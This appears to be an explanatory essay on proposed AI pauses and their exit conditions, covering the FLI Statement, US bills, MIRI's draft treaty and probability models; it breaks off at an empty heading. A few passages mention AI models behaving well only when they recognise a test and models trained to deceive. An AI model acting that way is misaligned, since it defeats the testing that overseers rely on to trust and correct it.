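# When a temporary AI pause cannot end: exit conditions that may never be met

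## What a pause is, how it can end, and where things stand

An AI pause is a proposed temporary stop on building artificial intelligence more powerful than what already exists. Researchers, campaigners and some politicians have proposed versions since the spring of 2023. The proposals cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most of them stem from worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance on nearly all cognitive tasks. Supporters usually want development to resume once a condition is met, such as scientists agreeing on how to build these systems safely or a government setting up an agency to review them. But the condition may never be met, or it may be met without anyone being able to prove it. The temporary stop would then continue indefinitely, even though nobody had voted for a permanent one.

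A *halt* is any binding stop on training AI models more capable than those that exist. AI companies put off training runs voluntarily in 2026, but those delays were not halts because the companies could resume whenever they chose. A *pause* is a halt that its makers intend to end. An *exit condition* is whatever must be true before the authorities loosen or lift a halt, and an *open-ended halt* has an exit condition but no end date. A *de facto permanent ban* is a halt that is written as temporary but has no realistic prospect of ending. That label is a forecast, so two people can read the same law and disagree about whether it fits.

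### Four ways to end a halt

Whoever drafts a halt can provide for its end by date, by condition or by someone's discretion, or can make no provision at all.

| Kind of ending | What lifts the halt | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The calendar | The halt lapses |
| Condition | A finding that the condition holds | Usually the halt continues, unless the drafters chose otherwise |
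| Discretion | A decision by a named official or body | The halt continues if the official's power is to release, and lapses if it is to extend |
| No provision | A new law or treaty | The halt continues |

If a halt has a set end date, nobody has to judge anything when the day arrives, so it ends on schedule whether or not anyone has learned to build the next models safely. (A rule that ends a halt on a set date unless lawmakers renew it is a *sunset clause*.) A condition ties the ending to the reason for the halt, but someone has to judge whether it has been met, for instance by deciding what counts as a scientific consensus and whether one has formed. If the ending is instead left to someone's discretion, with no fixed test, the halt is easier to adjust as knowledge grows and also easier for a new government to drop.

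Legislation now before the United States Congress combines two of the four. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed companion bills to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the bills would also pause systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal safety and review process is working, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. A willing government could meet the pause's exit condition within a few years, since it has the power to set up an agency. An unwilling one could presumably keep the pause running by never staffing the department. The ban on superintelligence has no exit condition, and only a further act of Congress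 could undo it.

The *default rule*, which determines what happens when nobody acts, can matter as much as the exit condition. Two laws could share the same exit condition, a scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe, but have different defaults. Under law A, training stays illegal until an agency certifies that the consensus exists. Under law B, the ban lasts five years and is renewed each time only if the agency certifies that the consensus is still missing. If scientists are split and the agency cannot agree on a finding either way, the ban continues under law A but lapses under law B. A determined minority inside the agency could therefore prolong the ban under law A, or end it under law B, by blocking certification. Legislatures and international bodies deadlock often enough that the choice of default largely determines the outcome.

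### Compute, overhang and alignment

The 10²⁵ in the Sanders bill refers to *training compute*, the total computation that goes into making a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of word fragments in its training text, then by six. A model with 200 billion adjustable values and 8 trillion word fragments comes to 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under 10²⁵. Compute appeals to legislators as a trigger because very large runs need buildings full of specialised chips that inspectors can find, and because a developer can estimate compute before training begins much more easily than it can predict what the finished model will be able to do.

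*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much less training compute developers need each year to reach a fixed capability. If, for illustration, methods improved threefold a year, a capability that cost 10²⁵ FLOP at the start of a halt would take about 4 × 10²² FLOP five years later. If the threshold stayed at 10²⁵ FLOP, developers could by then train the models that legislators had meant to stop without crossing it. To hold capability level, a halt therefore needs a threshold that falls over time.

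The same improvements produce an *overhang*, meaning capability that developers could reach quickly once a halt ends, because chips and methods improved while training was illegal. Suppose that during a halt, the compute in the largest affordable run grows tenfold, and better methods come to need only a tenth of the compute for the same result. The first run afterwards could then match what would have taken a hundred times the compute of the largest run before the halt. The size of the overhang depends on whether the halt also covers chip-making and research. A large overhang makes ending the halt more dangerous, which gives officials a reason to keep extending it.

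*Alignment* is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, including when it is unobserved or very capable. Those last two cases make it hard to certify that an exit condition has been met, because testers can't see how a system behaves when no one is watching, and under a halt they can test only systems weaker than the ones in question.

### From dates to conditions, 2023 to 2026

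The best-known early proposal defined the pause by its length. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organised an open letter asking developers to stop training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024) stresses the words "at least", which made six months a minimum and left the end date open. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that other research and products already on the market could continue. More than 30,000 people signed, but the companies did not stop. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that this was because executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". When the six months ran out, the institute called for government regulation in *As Six-Month Pause Letter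 Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Because no pause ever began, the episode is weak evidence about whether a pause can be ended by a date.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about advanced AI for some twenty years, thought six months absurdly short. In a March 2023 article for the magazine TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he wrote that the moratorium on large new training runs must be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions. His reason was that people normally learn from a technological disaster and try again, whereas a failure with superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it. On that premise a date is the wrong kind of ending, because a halt that expires a day too early has achieved nothing. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit he co-founded, has since drafted an international agreement for such a halt.)

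By then, other researchers were tying pauses to tests. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that frontier developers pause based on the results of evaluations for dangerous capabilities. It drew on a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that companies should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey is too small to show much beyond the general opinion in the field, and agreement on when to pause does not establish what would justify resuming development.

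By October 2025, the Future of Life Institute was tying the end of a halt to conditions instead of a date. Its new Statement on Superintelligence, published in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, called for a prohibition "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree on safety and the public strongly consents. Sympathetic readers disagreed about what to call this. A signatory writing in Asia Times described it as a call for a global ban and, unlike the 2023 letter, not a temporary pause. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, which counted over 50,000 signatures, used the word "moratorium", which ordinarily implies an end. Both descriptions fit the text, and whether a reader sees a pause or a ban depends on whether they expect the conditions to be met.

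In 2026 the AI companies joined the argument, worried about recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems can design and build their own successors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company in May, and that the length of task AI can reliably complete alone was doubling about every four months. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development so that alignment research and social institutions could keep up.

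Anthropic spelled out conditions for starting such a pause. According to the passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* pointed out that the company did not promise to stop alone. For ending the pause, Anthropic gave only the purpose of letting research and institutions keep up, which is a very loose exit condition.

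More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" at the end of July, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" but that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to set the pace of the whole frontier, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools (the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction, which is closer to scheduling development than to stopping it.

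In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing means giving companies time to align and safeguard their models and giving outside evaluators time to check, and that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He thinks current models are different, and that an extra year or two of study before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His argument therefore gives the delay a rough length. It also implies that researchers would eventually learn nothing more during a stop that kept them from ever seeing stronger models, which counts against waiting for a complete solution.

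### Where things stand in December 2026

No binding halt is in force in the United States, and there is no public sign of one elsewhere. The Trump administration relies on voluntary commitments from industry, according to Landes, and frames advanced AI as a competition with China. The Sanders and Casar bills are still in committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless their sponsors reintroduce them. The most concrete step between governments that Amodei could point to in late November was an American hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which does not restrict training runs.

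The November midterm elections changed the prospects somewhat. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin reckons that Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate, and he thinks some AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to get past a filibuster. But President Trump strongly opposes pacing and any binding AI regulation. Overriding his veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even a united Democratic party would need eleven Republicans in the Senate and as many as forty in the House. The same hurdles would protect a halt once it became law, since a repeal bill would have to clear them too.

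At the end of November, Congress was negotiating something narrower. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* described proposals to tighten export controls on AI chips, which members hoped to attach to a defence bill that must pass before the end of the year. On 30 November, two of the leading companies asked for more. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlined federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day.

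Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first and that the benefits of AI are great, and he believes safe development is possible. Yet his outline includes two small halts that would end in different ways. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes both. The first would bar a much more capable new model from helping to build its successors, except through safety work, for 60 to 90 days. It would end on a set date unless a qualified agency extended it. The second would let regulators block training or deployment past certain capability thresholds until safety had improved to match, which is an exit condition. The essay proposes no values for the thresholds. If no developer could ever show the matching improvement, the second halt would be open-ended.

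Critics on the other side think all this is beside the point. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who gains little by slowing down and should stop the car. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say more plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. That condition sets aside objections about China and cheating.

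Two people could sign the same pause agreement today, with the same exit condition, and disagree about whether the pause had failed if that condition were never met. Someone who supports a pause to give alignment research more time expects the research to produce results, and would see decades without any as a failure. Someone who wants to keep an unsafe technology from being built would see the same decades as protection, for as long as nobody could show that building it was safe.

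## How an exit condition becomes impossible to meet

An exit condition can stay unmet because it is impossible, so that no amount of research or politics will ever make it true. It may instead be uncertifiable, which means it could come true but nobody could show this to whoever has to decide. Or it may only be slow to be met. Suppose the condition is that engineers have a reliable way to control superintelligence. If no such method exists, the condition is impossible. If engineers find one but no test can tell it from methods that only appear to work, the condition is true but uncertifiable. If the method and a convincing test are both found in 2075, the condition was possible and certifiable but slow to be met.

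Slow, uncertifiable and impossible conditions look alike for decades, because the halt continues in each case, but they call for different responses. If a condition is slow, lawmakers can wait or fund more research. If it is uncertifiable, they need a different standard of proof or a different judge. If it is impossible, they can only make the ban openly permanent or lift it despite the risk. Impossible and uncertifiable conditions are both *unmeetable*, and so is a slow one if the wait is longer than any period people can plan for.

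Two real texts show how drafters arrive at such conditions, probably without intending to. One is the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. The other is a bill that Senator Sanders introduced in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in June, to stop the construction of AI data centres. (It is separate from the September bills on superintelligence that Sanders proposed with Casar.)

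### A standard of proof that no method can reach

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which had 71,390 signatures in a recent count, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" two conditions hold. The first is a "broad scientific consensus" that development "will be done safely and controllably", and the second is "strong public buy-in". "Will be done" is a prediction about conduct, so scientists would have to agree both that a safe method exists and that developers will use it. "Not lifted before" sets a minimum, and doesn't commit anyone to lifting the prohibition once both conditions hold. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) misquotes the Statement with "until" in place of "not lifted before", which turns the minimum into an end point.

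The Statement also doesn't specify how safe a superintelligence must be. If it requires no chance of catastrophe, the condition is impossible to meet, because no engineering method can guarantee that for anything. Zvi Mowshowitz signed the Statement, but in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* he doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He interprets the Statement as requiring a very low risk, which is how societies treat most dangerous technologies.

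Regulators in other industries do work this way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued against the Statement in a November 2025 debate, which Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. He said aviation regulators ask manufacturers for positive claims about a plane's parts, such as that the chemistry of a turbine meets a technical standard, rather than for proof that the plane won't crash. Tegmark, defending the Statement, responded with the example of nuclear power, where he said a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building.

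Nobody could establish a figure like that from experience alone. Being 95% confident that meltdowns are rarer than one per 10,000 reactor-years would take about 30,000 reactor-years without one. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of an AI system, and it isn't obvious what the parts would be. Ball doubted that anyone could find the right claims to test for systems this general. Tegmark thought a regulator could name the harms society will not accept, such as helping terrorists make bioweapons or overthrowing the government, and leave companies to show that the risk of each is small enough. That would make the standard demanding rather than impossible, but it is uncertain whether companies could meet it, because a risk bound is only as reliable as the method used to calculate it.

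Researchers have also not agreed on a definition of superintelligence, as Roussel and colleagues note. Ball imagined a system that has solved the open problems of mathematics, reasons about law better than any human and speeds up AI research. He said he expected one by about 2030, without the dangers Tegmark fears. A statute might or might not cover such a system. Tegmark would avoid the problem by regulating harms, but the Statement names superintelligence, and scientists can hardly certify superintelligence as safe before they agree on a definition.

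### Whether anyone can test what nobody may build

Ball's main objection to the Statement is that its first condition for lifting the ban is circular. Scientists must agree that superintelligence will be safe, and they need evidence to agree. Ball thinks they can't get that evidence by speculation, because "you have to build at least big parts of it" and study the result in a constrained setting. But the ban forbids building it. Ball told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he puts the chance of superintelligence arriving within 20 years at upwards of 80%, so his objection doesn't come from thinking it is far off.

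If Ball is right, a safe design might exist, but no one could certify it because the ban would keep anyone from finding out. He found this worse than an outright prohibition. In the written exchange that Mowshowitz collected, Ball said he would have stayed silent if the Statement had asked for superintelligence never to be built, and that his concern was the phrase "until proven safe". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the Statement, was surprised because he had thought the clause was a concession to people like Ball.

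A drafter can break the circle by exempting one authorised laboratory. Ball anticipated this and objected that only a specially sanctioned group could then do the research, which would give it a monopoly, perhaps in the form of a cartel of governments. The Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes him calling this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". His worry is serious, but it concerns who would hold power while meeting the condition rather than whether the condition can be met.

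The other reply is that evidence can come in stages. Researchers can study components, test models somewhat weaker than the forbidden ones, and check whether methods that controlled one generation still control the next. Ball's own aviation example supports this, since regulators approve a great deal about an aircraft before it flies. So does his hypothetical ban, which would allow GPT-6 and forbid GPT-7 when GPT-5 was the current model. Researchers could then study GPT-6, which would be only one generation behind the first forbidden model.

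Staged evidence is persuasive only if danger grows gradually. If a model behaves well in tests because it recognises them, and weaker models couldn't recognise them, then researchers can learn little about it from the weaker models' good results. Whether researchers can gather staged evidence also depends on where the halt begins. Mowshowitz reads the Statement as leaving ordinary AI development alone, which would let researchers test successively stronger models almost up to superintelligence. A halt on everything more capable than today's models would leave them with only theory and existing systems. The circularity objection is therefore much stronger against a broad halt than against the Statement, although Ball aimed it at the Statement.

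### Who can block a finding, and who can make one

An exit condition that requires experts to agree may not be met even when the evidence is sound. Suppose a panel of 20 scientists must be unanimous, and each has an independent 95% chance of accepting sound evidence. The panel has only a 36% chance of agreeing (0.95^20). If 15 votes are enough, the chance rises to more than 99.9%. Real scientists read the same papers and influence one another, so their votes are not independent, but requiring unanimity still makes agreement less likely. Unanimity is also impossible if even one member believes that nobody could ever control a superintelligence.

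"Broad" presumably means less than unanimous, but it doesn't specify how much less or whose opinion counts. If the field includes everyone who works on AI, many of them work for the companies that want the ban lifted. If it includes only people who study catastrophic risk, the group leans toward keeping the ban. A low threshold makes it easier to lift the ban by mistake, while a high one lets a small group of dissenters keep it in place. Reducing one of these risks increases the other, and the Statement leaves the choice of threshold for later.

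The Statement also names nobody to determine whether its exit condition has been met. If no official has that duty, the condition can be met without anything changing. Kokotajlo pointed out that the Statement is not a detailed policy proposal, and Mowshowitz describes its purpose as making widespread opposition visible. It would be unfair to fault a two-line petition for not designating an agency, but a statute that copied its wording would have the same gap.

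"Strong public buy-in" raises the same questions about a much larger group. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Mowshowitz cites a similar figure, along with only 5% support for the status quo. These figures measure support for having a condition, not how many people would consent once scientists said they were satisfied. They also don't settle what share would count as "strong" or whether the rest of the world gets a say. A reader commenting under Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both tests. Probably few would have, but none was required to, so their record doesn't show that the tests are impossible to meet. A referendum or a vote in a legislature would at least provide a way to certify public consent.

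### The lifting clause of the data-centre bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) is drafted much more precisely and has a stranger exit condition. It would forbid building or upgrading AI data centres from the day it became law. It would not stop anyone from training a model in an existing data centre, so it limits the means of training but does not halt training itself. The Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes the prohibition as "temporary", though it has no end date.

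Construction could resume only after Congress had enacted one or more laws that "ensure" a list of outcomes, and only if a provision in those laws "expressly terminates the moratorium". The list has eight items:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to make sure they are safe and effective and do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity".
- Policies prevent job displacement due to AI.
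- The American people share in the wealth that the big technology companies generate.
- New data centres do not raise consumers' utility bills.
- They do not worsen the threat of climate change or harm the environment.
- Affected communities can approve or reject them.
- They receive no government subsidy.
- They create union jobs with strong labour standards.

Congress could meet some of these conditions through legislation alone, such as by forbidding a subsidy or giving a town a veto. Others depend on facts that no statute can ensure. For example, a data centre that draws power from a grid with any gas or coal on it arguably worsens climate change. Taken literally, then, at least one of the conditions may be impossible to meet.

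The eight required outcomes would matter less in practice than they seem to, because one Congress cannot bind the next. A later law could end the moratorium by declaring it over, even if that law ensured none of the eight. If Congress achieved all eight but left out the express termination, the moratorium would continue. So only the termination provision would have legal effect, and the list serves as a political promise about what Congress would require before lifting the moratorium. Although the bill states an exit condition, it would operate much like a halt with no provision for ending, since only a new law could lift it.

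Nobody would have to certify that the outcomes had been achieved. The Secretary of Energy would have to publish quarterly reports on each data centre's emissions, noise and wages, among other things. These would show whether a centre had taken subsidies, but would contain little information about consumers' bills and none about whether AI was displacing workers or whether its products were safe.

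A separate section would ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without laws "comparable" to those on the list. American lawmakers would not yet have written those laws when the ban began, so foreign governments would have to match legislation that did not exist. Expressly terminating the construction moratorium would not end the export ban. For each country, the ban's end would depend on its own legislature passing laws that American officials accepted as comparable.

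Ball had predicted part of this in the debate with Tegmark, four months before Sanders introduced the bill. He said political pressure would add demands unrelated to catastrophe to any approval system, such as a rule that a model must not cause job losses. The second item on the list is close to that. Supporters of the bill would answer, fairly, that job losses are worth preventing in their own right, but each demand a group adds to an exit condition makes it harder to meet. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists no action on the Senate bill after its referral to committee on 25 March, so for now the clause matters mainly as an example of drafting.

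### Why lifting can look more dangerous each year

Overhang is the capability that developers could reach quickly once a halt ends. It grows during the halt, which makes the exit condition harder to meet. Suppose that better chips and methods together quadruple what an affordable training run can achieve each year. If an agency lifts the halt after one year, it allows a fourfold jump in what such a run can achieve, compared with about a thousandfold after five years (4⁵ = 1,024) and about a millionfold after ten. Evidence from existing models might reassure people about the fourfold jump but be almost worthless for the millionfold one, so safety research can make progress every year and still fall further behind what the agency needs to know.

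Raising the limit in steps avoids the sudden jump, but it takes a long time. If the agency raises the limit fourfold every six months, the limit grows sixteenfold a year while what developers could afford grows fourfold. The gap then shrinks by a factor of four each year, so a five-year halt takes another five years to unwind. Inspectors would have to keep enforcing the limits throughout, and officials could stop raising them at any step.

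The growth rate here is an assumption, and it depends on what the halt covers. The data-centre bill would limit the build-up by preventing new construction in the United States, but methods would keep improving. Under the Statement, little overhang would form at first, because developers could keep advancing until they were close to superintelligence. After that, overhang would accumulate as it would under any other halt.

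### How long a condition can stay unmet

An exit condition can take longer to meet than most people are willing to wait, even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose a condition has a 5% chance of being met in any given year, regardless of what happened before. The average wait is 20 years, but a government that plans for 20 years has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of overrunning its plan. The chance that the condition is still unmet after 50 years is about 8%.

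A halt is less likely to end if it requires several conditions to be met. Suppose it requires four independent conditions, and each has a 70% chance of coming true within 20 years and then staying true. The chance that all four do is 0.7⁴, or 24%. Four is a realistic number, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes four conditions for lifting the halt it recommends.

However, the conditions usually aren't independent. They tend to share causes, such as a breakthrough in alignment or a friendly government, that make them succeed or fail together. If a breakthrough gives each condition a 95% chance in half of all possible futures, and each has only a 45% chance in the other half, the overall chance for any single condition is still 70%. But the chance of meeting all four rises to 43%, because the successes are concentrated in the same futures. If all four were always met or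 missed together, the chance would be 70%.

The eight items in the data-centre bill are close to that extreme when it comes to passing them into law, because a single majority in Congress could put them all in one act. The Statement's two conditions probably reinforce each other too, since many people who say "not until it is safe" might consent once scientists agreed that it was. But one condition can also become less likely as another becomes more likely. If AI systems below the line take many jobs while alignment research matures, public consent could collapse just as the scientific consensus forms. The chance of meeting both conditions would then be lower than the product of their separate chances.

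### What people can learn from the wait

As the years go by, people will want to know whether the condition is slow or can never be met. Suppose they begin by giving a 20% chance to "never", which may mean that the condition is impossible or that nobody could certify it. Otherwise it has the same 5% chance a year as before. After 20 years without success, a condition of the "never" kind has failed with certainty, while a slow one had a 36% chance of still being unmet. The updated probability of "never" is

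0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.36) ≈ 0.41.

So after 20 years of failure, the probability that the condition is impossible to meet has risen from 20% to about 41%. It reaches 50% only after 27 years. The chance of meeting the condition within the next 20 years falls from 51% at the start to 38% after 20 years of failure.

How much anyone learns depends heavily on how fast success was supposed to come. The table starts from the same 20% in every row.

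| Yearly chance of success, if the condition can be met | "Never" after 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 23% | 27% |
| 5% | 29% | 41% | 66% |
| 10% | 42% | 67% | 94% |

If everybody expected a very slow process, 20 years of failure are almost no evidence that the condition can never be met. People's initial beliefs matter too. With the 5% rate, someone who began by giving "never" a 5% chance would be at 13% after 20 years, and someone who began at 60% would be at 81%. They would still disagree, and each could reasonably feel that events had been consistent with their view.

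The calculation also assumes that the yearly chance stays the same during the halt. If Ball is right about circularity, that assumption is wrong. A halt that stops the experiments needed for a consensus can prevent researchers from meeting a condition they would otherwise have met. The years of failure would then reflect the halt more than the limits of science.

People can learn more about whether an exit condition can be met from milestones than from the fact that the halt is still running. Suppose researchers name an intermediate result, such as a test that reliably catches models that outside teams have secretly trained to deceive. Say the chance of getting there within ten years is 60% if the full condition can be met and 20% if it can't. Missing the milestone then raises the suspicion that the condition is impossible from 20% to 33%, and reaching it lowers that suspicion to about 8%.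 In the slowest row of the table, ten years of waiting without milestones moved it by only two points. The milestones have to be written down before the halt begins, because afterwards both sides will have reasons to choose ones that suit them. The Statement contains none, and the closest thing in the data-centre bill is the Secretary of Energy's quarterly report.

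## The case for a halt with no end date

Some supporters of a halt refuse to set an end date because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has developed this position in the most detail. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI's technical governance team, calls for a halt that lasts as long as humanity needs, "be that years, decades, or centuries". The halt would end once there was "justified confidence" that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher expect reaching that confidence to take years or decades of focused work, and concede that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for it.

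Barnett and Scher intend the halt to be temporary, unlike campaigners who want a permanent ban, but they don't think anyone can honestly say when it will end.

### Why not set a date?

A legislator would find very little to base an end date on. In a 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky offered one of the few estimates. AI had taken more than 60 years to get from its first ideas to that year's systems, and he guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. He was drawing an analogy with a different problem, not making a forecast. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's treaty plans, Scher (2025) said only that the work might take a lot of time and that the amount was unclear.

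When the uncertainty is this wide, any end date is likely to be badly wrong. Suppose someone thinks a solution will take between 3 and 100 years, and considers each doubling of the time equally likely, so that a solution is as likely to arrive between years 5 and 10 as between years 10 and 20. A ten-year halt would then have only a 34% chance of lasting long enough. A 90% chance would require a halt of about 70 years, but there would be an even chance of finding the solution by year 17, in which case the halt would continue for more than 50 years after it was needed. A halt that ends when a solution is found avoids both errors, provided that people can recognise the solution.

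Lawmakers could set a shorter date and renew it, but developers might then wait out the halt. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that developers confident the halt would lapse could prepare before it expired. He cites 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre. A company that expected a five-year halt to lapse could therefore start building in the fourth year and be ready to train when it ended. To prevent this, the parties might have to restrict the preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. Every interested group would also know from the expiry date when to concentrate its lobbying.

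Leaving out an end date makes waiting more expensive, because companies don't know how long to keep idle chips and staff. They would still try to end the halt, and Finke expects them to work hard at satisfying whatever condition the agreement sets, regardless of its intent. He also expects others to try to keep the halt in place even if safe development becomes possible. Much of the lobbying would probably shift from the renewal vote to the decision on whether the condition has been met.

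Regulators don't allow a company to sell a drug until trials show that it works, and the rule isn't defective just because some drugs never pass. By the same argument, if no reliable method of controlling a superintelligence exists, a halt that waits for one should never end. The technology would be the problem, and a rule that ended the halt anyway would only hide that problem. Some supporters of a pause accept this in advance. They want it to last until the world agrees on a solution, and they say it will in effect be permanent if no solution is possible.

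This reasoning is sound when the condition is impossible to meet because the technology can't be made safe. It is weaker when a safe method exists but nobody can certify it, although supporters can fairly reply that using an uncertified method would still be a gamble. It fails when the condition's wording makes it impossible to meet, as with the data-centre bill's requirement that new construction not worsen climate change. An unmet condition is evidence of danger only if people would probably have met it if the danger were gone.

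### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from developing superintelligence until it can be done safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The coalition would limit the size of training runs and restrict some AI research, but people could keep using existing AI systems.

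Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions, and say that the details are open to debate:

- Alignment researchers have a years-long record of successfully solving alignment-related problems.
- There is an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls exist on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI.
- The world has created a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution.

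World leaders might also want progress on unemployment, the concentration of power and other problems that AI could cause.

The research record is probably the easiest of these conditions to meet, since researchers could build it up on systems that the halt allows. A consensus on methods for superintelligence is harder, for the same reasons that apply to any expert finding about a system nobody has built. Finke suggests that the parties could judge misuse controls by how well they prevent incidents with existing AI. One database he cites lists 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributes 211 to malicious actors. But someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause incidents deliberately, and a decade with few incidents under restrictions would be weak evidence about what happens without them.

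Finke is also doubtful about the global project because it would need cooperation that may be unprecedented. It could also become powerful relative to any single member state, so governments may not want to create it. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could prolong the halt by staying out. Finke assumes the limits would still bind everyone outside the project. If so, meeting the conditions would let one monitored institution proceed but would not let companies resume competing.

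None of the four conditions appears in the draft's articles on revision and duration. Article XV gives the agreement "unlimited duration". Under Article XIV, amendments take effect by consensus of an Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China. These two governments would therefore decide whether to lift the halt, and either could refuse even if all four conditions were met. Scher and colleagues regard the consensus rule as a strength because it protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it. They expect the council to expand, which would give more governments a veto.

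A country could withdraw from the treaty with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, but leaving would not free it from the halt. It would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, and other countries could still act against it if it tried to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues argue for a long halt on the grounds that alignment is probably difficult and that it is hard to be confident in any solution. They allow that a shorter halt, such as five years, might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but say it might not be enough. Since experts disagree about how hard the problem is, they want the world to be prepared for a long halt, which leaders could shorten if they later thought it safe. They add that governments would probably want at least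 several years to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, even if researchers solved alignment quickly.

A halt might be shorter if AI systems could do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues think this might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today, but they would not rely on it. Early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Researchers would also need either to align the early systems or to get useful work out of misaligned ones, and to know that they had succeeded. These doubts are a good reason not to write a short deadline into a treaty, but they are weaker evidence that a halt would last decades, since they show only that a shortcut might fail.

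The case for preparing for a long halt also depends on leaders being able to shorten a long halt more easily than extend a short one. That is plausible if a short halt lapses by default. But under MIRI's consensus rule, every government on the council would have to agree to end the halt early.

Scher and colleagues admit that making their agreement last as long as necessary "may not be practical", because countries outside it or secret projects inside it could build superintelligence. World leaders might eventually have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

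The length of the halt therefore depends on how long the agreement survives, whatever its terms. Suppose alignment takes 30 years to solve on average, the agreement survives for 20 years on average, and the yearly chances of a solution and of a collapse are constant. The solution then has only a 40% chance of arriving before the agreement collapses. Leaving out an end date keeps the halt from expiring too early, but the halt could still end too early in other ways.

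### Smarter humans as a way out

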